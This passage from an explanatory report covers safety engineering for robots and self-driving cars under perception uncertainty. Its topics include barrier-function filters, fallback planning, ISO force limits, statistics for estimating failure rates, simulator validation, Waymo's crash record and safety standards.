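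Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. They subtracted a constant 0.2 (apparently radians, or about 11 degrees) from the measured tilt. From the same starting point, a standard filter let the Segway leave the safe region, but the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run the error reached 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Each comparison shows one run per filter.

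The wall robot can always satisfy its rule by stopping, but a Segway may have no command that satisfies the tightened condition. In that case, the filter violates the condition as little as possible, which weakens the guarantee.

### Margins that change with the uncertainty

A robot that always allows for the largest likely error in its perception moves slowly even when the actual error is small. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that adjusts its extra caution 50 times a second to the current uncertainty in the robot's position. The controller was tested on a tracked robot following a winding path around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. Without extra caution, the robot fell off after 24 seconds. With a fixed amount, it stayed safe but was off its intended path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for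 the adaptive version. Another controller, which became more cautious near obstacles but ignored the current uncertainty, stayed safe in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real platform.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that this type of filter keeps a robot inside the original safe region only while the error in the state estimate is small. Beyond a threshold, it guarantees only that the robot stays within a larger region, which may include places the robot was supposed to avoid. Making the filter too cautious causes its commands to jump in response to tiny changes in the estimate, which lowers the threshold.

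*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) shows that limit in simulation. With large errors, the adaptive method of Daş and colleagues let a drone collide in 15.7% of 1,000 flights, only slightly better than the 17.7% for a standard filter. A stricter filter, which looks for a single command that is safe for every position the robot might be in, had no collisions. In a simpler test, however, it was slow to get around the obstacle and sometimes ran out of time. If the robot could be on either side of the obstacle's centre, steering left is right for one position and wrong for the other.

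Rober and colleagues assume the worst case only for the part of the condition that the command cannot influence, and use the best estimate for the rest. They train a network to imitate this filter but to be less cautious where simulated runs show extra safety margin. The network had no collisions in their simulations, but it has no formal safety guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also tested the new filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the new filter and in seven of ten with a standard one. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance: if the filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the standard one about one time in ten. The researchers had also set the error bound to cover both the drift and the error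 they had added, but in an unfamiliar building they would not know how large the errors were.

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses unfamiliar inputs by using the perception model's uncertainty to set an error bound. It measures uncertainty, for example by how much five networks disagree, and multiplies it by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty found on familiar data. If that ratio is 3 metres per unit, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives the wall robot an error bound of 0.3 m, and an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.5 m, which makes it stop. The method kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation. It would not help at the glass door if all five networks agreed on the same wrong distance.

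### The cost of excess caution

Gonzales and colleagues measured what caution costs when a simulated robot has to pass people whose movements it can only predict roughly.

| Safety margin for prediction errors | Head-on meeting: collisions | Head-on meeting: goal reached | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
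| Adaptive | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

In the head-on meeting, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot rarely reached its goal in the eight seconds allowed. In the crowd, the robot collided more often and reached its goal less often with the fixed margin than with the adaptive one, possibly because a robot that keeps hesitating stays in people's way for longer. Owners may also switch off a safety system that makes a robot useless.

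### Keeping a fallback within reach

A drone whose camera fails over a busy road needs somewhere to land, so slowing down does not help. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method for making sure that a robot has a safe fallback before the failure happens. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

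At each step, their method computes two plans. The normal plan uses the camera. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without it, such as speed and tilt, and has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the camera. The drone, for example, could be standing in a field. Both plans begin with the same command, so the robot can still switch to the fallback after carrying it out. If no normal plan allows a fallback, the robot has to choose a different route or wait.

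In a simplified simulation, two drones had to cross a road. The first kept the field on the near side within reach as a fallback landing site, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a path from which it could reach the far side instead. The second computed its fallback only after its camera had failed, and it came down on the road. Both drones had a monitor that detected camera failure perfectly, so the simulation shows the value of planning a fallback in advance but doesn't test failure detection.

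A second test included an imperfect monitor. A simulated aircraft taxied along a runway, using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Rain, snow or darkness could degrade the network's estimates. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway; the other stops were unnecessary.

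The guarantee puts the probability of staying safe at no less than

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where δ is the failure rate chosen for the monitor, n is the number of perception failures in the calibration runs, and D measures how much the failures in use differ from those. Developers who want a total failure rate of 10% need at least ten recorded failures, and for 0.1% they need at least 1,000. D was zero in the aircraft test because the weather in both sets of runs came from the same mix. Nobody can calculate it for weather that the calibration runs left out. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a false alarm.

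### When stopping is dangerous

The aircraft could stop safely because nothing was following it. On a motorway in fog with 50 metres of visibility, a driver at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. An autonomous car that stops in its lane because it cannot see may therefore be hit from behind. The hard shoulder is safer, but the car has to find it, perhaps with the sensors that have just failed. The car could keep a recent map of the shoulder, much as the drone keeps a field within reach. Slowing down without stopping can also be the wrong choice, as it was for the Waymo car that drove on into floodwater.

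A robot holding something, such as a glass, has a similar problem. If its gripper needs power to stay closed, an emergency stop that cuts the power will make it drop the glass. A spring can keep the gripper shut without power, but it will also keep hold of a trapped finger.

A balancing humanoid falls over if it switches off. If its weight is centred 0.9 metres above its feet and its joints lock, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 10 degrees in 0.9 seconds. Its recovery set might consist of kneeling or sitting positions, which take time and control to reach. A humanoid can balance using joint and motion sensors, so it may still be able to kneel after its cameras fail, provided the floor around it is clear.

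### Moving for a better view and touching to check

A robot can also act to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide has to pass through a 1-metre gap, which leaves 20 cm on each side. It cannot enter safely with a position error of up to 30 cm, but it can if a short detour gives it a clearer view and cuts the error to 10 cm.

Controllers often miss such detours because engineers design the position estimate and the movement separately. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) optimises them together. The method estimates how large the perception error is in each place and computes the range of positions the robot could occupy along a path. A path with more informative views has a narrower range, so the controller may choose it even if it is longer. In simulation, the robot moved to gather information while staying within its limits. On hardware, a small wheeled TurtleBot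 used its onboard images to avoid obstacles and did so more safely than with the comparison methods. The safety guarantee holds only while the perception error stays within the measured bounds.

A robot can use touch to resolve some uncertainties that another image cannot. When the kitchen robot's depth camera measures the distance to the wall behind a glass instead of to the glass itself, the robot can move its hand slowly along the line of sight until it touches something. At 2 cm per second, a hand that reacts within 50 milliseconds moves only 1 mm after contact. The touch has to be gentle, because a push of about 0.9 N at a height of 10 cm tips over a 300-gram glass with a base 6 cm wide. The typical force error of the TaF-Foundation touch model is more than twice that, so a simple contact signal may work better here than a force estimate.

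### What the guarantees assume

Three of these methods have worked on real robots, and the error bound came from a different place each time.

| Work | Test | Source of the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Simulated Segway | Chosen in advance |
| Daş and colleagues | Real tracked robot | 95% range from the robot's own position estimator |
| Rober and colleagues | Real four-legged robot | Set to cover known drift and an added error |
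| Leeman and colleagues | Real wheeled robot | Measured errors |
| Yun and Azizan | Simulated car and four-legged robot | Current uncertainty, scaled by past errors |
| Sinha and colleagues | Simulated drone and aircraft | Chosen in advance, with a monitor to detect larger errors |

The hardware tests show that allowing for a roughly known error can prevent collisions and falls. They do not cover cases where the bound on that error is wrong, as it would be at the glass door. The guarantee from Rahaman and colleagues also requires the planner to find a path that satisfies all the constraints at every step, and a crowded corridor may not have one.

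### Protection that does not depend on recognition

Limits on force and speed protect a person the robot has failed to recognise. The main limits for industrial robots come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content became part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 in 2025. If a robot traps part of the body, the force may not exceed 140 N on the chest or hand, or 65 N on the face. A brief impact on the chest or hand may reach twice that force. Separate limits apply to pressure.

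A force limit F implies a speed limit:

v = F/√(Ms),

where s is the stiffness of the body part and M combines the two moving masses (1/M = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂). The specification treats the chest as a mass of 40 kg with a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may therefore hit it at no more than 0.63 m/s. A soft cover as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the limit to 0.89 m/s, as long as the cover can compress by at least 1.1 cm.

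Many robot arms also detect contact by comparing the torque in their joints with the torque the planned movement should require. If detection takes 20 milliseconds, an arm moving at 0.63 m/s travels 1.3 cm before it begins to brake. Contact detection therefore does little to soften the first impact, but it can stop the arm from crushing someone against a table.

A faster robot has to stop before anyone reaches it. A laser scanner can trigger the stop without recognising what has come close. The standard's formula for the required distance adds together how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops and the measurement errors in both positions. If the person's speed is unknown, the formula uses 1.6 m/s. If a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes for 0.3 seconds over 15 cm, it and the person can move a combined 0.89 m. Position errors totalling 10 cm raise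 the required distance to 0.99 m, and an allowance for an outstretched arm that the scanner might miss is added to that.

These protections depend on what the robot carries. A knife can cut with a force far below 140 N, and a gentle bump can spill boiling water. They also work only for light or slow machines. Under the same formula, the speed limit for a 1,500 kg car hitting a person's chest would be 0.28 m/s, a third of a slow walking pace.

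## Measuring reliability before and during deployment

Limits on force and speed cannot protect people from heavy or fast machines such as cars, so developers need evidence that these machines rarely fail.

### What a run of successes proves

If a robot picks up a glass in 20 out of 20 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 14%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. One failure in the 20 trials would raise the bound to about 22%.

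For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Most published tests are much smaller. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at fewer than 15 trials per task. Even a policy that succeeds in all 15 trials could still have a failure rate of 18%. Small tests also rank policies poorly. If two policies each succeed 70% of the time and get 20 trials, their results will differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time, so a score of 16 against 12 is weak evidence that one policy is better.

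The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred successes with the glass in one spot are little evidence that the robot will succeed with a glass at the other end of the table. Strictly speaking, a software update also resets the count to zero. Developers can reasonably carry over old results if they have only lowered the robot's top speed, but not if they have retrained its vision network.

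### What 96% means at work

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, or one failure in 25 attempts. If failures are independent, the robot would fill a box of ten parts without a failure about two-thirds of the time.

How much a failure matters depends mostly on how long a person needs to fix it. If a worker could pack a part in 10 seconds but needs two minutes to walk over, clear a fault and restart the robot, a 4% failure rate takes an average of 4.8 seconds of human time per part, so the robot saves about half the labour. If each repair takes five minutes, the average rises to 12 seconds, and packing by hand would take less labour. With a 1% failure rate, five-minute repairs would take an average of only 3 seconds per part.

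A success rate also treats all failures alike. If the robot drops a part, notices and picks it up again, nobody has to intervene. If it puts the wrong part in the box and nobody notices, the mistake may stop the assembly line an hour later.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando argues that research papers often leave out the human labour that keeps a robot running. For example, a paper might report that a robot rarely collides with anything but omit that an engineer keeps restarting it. Ando proposes that every paper include a short card listing the success rate without human help, the set-up time, the number of interventions and the slowest response times. Researchers would write "not measured" where they have no data, and a high success rate would not make up for missing evidence on safety, security or software updates. Nobody has yet shown that such a card predicts how a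 robot will perform in service, but Ando suggests testing this by checking whether robots with better records later need fewer interventions.

### Which tasks have reached production

A 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI sorts 14 tasks by how close autonomous robots are to doing them commercially.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
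| Pilot | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, which would mean they fail less than a quarter as often as a robot with a 96% success rate. They also work in easier conditions. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, picks items in an area closed to people and calls for help when it cannot handle one.

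A laundry robot's success rate depends heavily on which items it folds. Robots from Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. But towels are all much alike. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

Epoch AI attributes mobile robots' lead over robots that handle objects partly to their greater tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Most demonstrations of robots handling objects take place in the setting the robot was trained for, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

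### Choosing which conditions to test

Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing the conditions carefully. Liao and colleagues first measured how a version of π0 performed on three tasks, such as setting a cup upright, across 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. They tested every combination in which the arm could reach the objects and the objects did not overlap. This took more than 700 real trials per task and 2,331 in total, or about 39 hours of testing at roughly a minute per trial.

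They then replayed the recorded results to see how few trials would have been enough. Their method, called active testing, starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores, and predicts a score for every untested condition, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The method then chooses the trial whose result should be most informative, for example one where several networks fitted to the same results make confident but different predictions. It updates the model with the new result and repeats the process.

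Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy that random testing reached with 100. This saves 20 to 40 minutes if each trial takes one minute, but it could save weeks if each trial required a closed road or a new fingertip. The tester has to estimate the robot's overall success rate from the model's predictions, because the method selects informative conditions and the success rate in those trials is therefore biased. The 3/n rule also no longer applies.

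The policy was most sensitive to the object's position, less to the camera's and least to the table's height. But the changes differed in size. The object positions were about 15 cm from those in training and the camera position about 75 cm, while the table height differed by only 2.5 cm. The method also covers only the conditions that testers list. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting constant, so no number of trials would have revealed a problem with dim light.

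### How well simulators predict real results

Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, but they help only if they predict what happens on a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built from Google's video generator Veo 2. After further training on robot recordings, the generator takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and produces the images that should follow. The robot's control policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. To test the policy in an unfamiliar scene, the researchers use an image editor to change the first image, for example by adding a new object.

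They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They tested their strongest policy with four kinds of change: a new background, a small extra object, a large extra object and a new object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the extra objects would do the least harm and the new object to pick up would do the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means the plotted pairs of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

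If that figure rests on only those four points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong about 14% of the time. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. A simulator that always predicted half the real success rate would have a correlation of 1, and the video simulator's predictions were too low. Developers can use it to choose which condition to work on first, but not to determine whether a robot fails 4% or 1% of the time.

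The simulator may be more useful for finding dangerous behaviour, because a test in generated video can't hurt anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. The generator still simulates contact and small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere in its videos.

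X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a more conventional simulator, which computes the physics of each scene. The company adjusted the simulated arms until they followed commands to within millimetres of the real ones. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, so a straight-line prediction leaves almost 30% of the variation in real scores unexplained. Training demonstrations for the benchmark's 44 tasks come from a plain green-screen booth, separate from the test scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to score well by memorising layouts. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of runs under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

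*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies without training them in its simulator. The best of five policies, a version of π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of runs across 120 household tasks. The software also records mistakes within successful runs, such as picking up an orange before the object named in the instruction. The success rate doesn't reflect these mistakes, which matter when the wrong object is dangerous, such as a knife.

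### Why rare crashes take so many miles

Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in 2016, and Schneier quotes their abstract in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. They used a slightly higher human death rate and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release.

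Smaller improvements take far more driving to demonstrate. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 7 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

The distances no longer look impossible. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the preceding three months. Even so, Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that nobody has enough data to compare deaths and that Waymo will need a billion miles. Human drivers would have about ten deaths in a billion miles. If Waymo had four or fewer, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have so few only about 3% of the time.

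### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo publishes the following crash rates for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
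| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault, compared with about 58 expected at the rate of human drivers. This is the best large-scale evidence that a robot can work reliably among the public.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so others can check the results. Its own crash data come from the reports it must send to NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

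Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. But without the adjustment, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides an independent check on Waymo's analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged 22% serious enough for a person to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same difference as in Waymo's analysis.

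IIHS found 71% fewer police-reportable crashes in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different kinds of crash over different years, and Waymo's weighting towards riskier streets may also widen the gap.

Critics object to what the comparison leaves out. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human figures exclude freeways, and these cities get hardly any snow. Waymo also cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. It is a fair baseline for judging what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, though a poor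 one for judging how good its cars could be.

### Fewer crashes, but new kinds of failure

Automated cars avoid many of the ordinary crashes that people cause when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. At intersections, for example, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. With gains this large, the overall crash rate can easily look good even if the cars handle a rare kind of scene badly.

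Suppose the cars meet an unfamiliar type of road closure once every million miles, mishandle 30% of them, and injure someone in one of every 20 mistakes. Over 271 million miles, they would make about 81 mistakes and have about four injury crashes. These crashes would raise the injury rate by only 0.015 per million miles, too little to notice next to the human rate of 3.77.

Waymo's crash record is therefore consistent with its recalls over floods, school buses and closed lanes. The crash rate is an average over the roads the cars have already driven, so it may not hold in a city where difficult scenes are more common.

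Regulators therefore need failure rates for particular scenes, such as road closures, as well as an overall crash rate.

### Staged release and incident reports

Companies can limit the harm from unforeseen failures by releasing a system in stages. In July 2026, Waymo was driving a new car model with a specialist on board. It was also about to start driving without a specialist in four new cities, at first only for employees and later for the public. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from a waiting list over about six months before it opened the service to everyone.

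Early stages reveal common failures much better than rare ones. A million miles without a serious injury would show only that the rate is below 3 per million miles, which is 14 times the human rate. The fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to lower that bound to the human rate. Evidence about the most serious crashes therefore comes mostly after the public has started to ride.

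This makes incident reports important, but the American system is a poor source of failure rates because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Of the companies in the data, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for measuring companies' safety claims.

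The reports also take a lot of work to use. For its study *Rise of the machines*, IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicates, then discard about a quarter of the remaining reports because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had happened. IIHS warns that reading and classifying reports by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

### What standards and the law require

Three standards cover most of this topic for cars. One of them, ISO 21448 (2022), addresses hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot see a van against a low sun. Developers must identify scenes that could lead to harm, reduce the risk through redesign or tighter operating limits, and search for dangerous scenes that nobody has thought of yet. They must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision.

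UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists what the argument has to cover and requires makers to monitor the system in service for signs that one of their assumptions was wrong. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide when its software is ready, and says its crash comparison is not meant to establish what is "safe enough".

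ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on machine learning in road vehicles, including how to specify and check training data and how to monitor a model after release. Developers still have to choose the measures and thresholds for their own system. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires compliance.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots, applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's autonomous behaviour and keep that behaviour within a defined task and space. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, they must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. If a machine-learning system with such behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone comes close, an independent body must assess it before sale.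 It is less clear whether this applies to a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

The regulation does not specify how many trials such a system must pass, or how many should involve smoke, glare or a worn sensor, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify those numbers.
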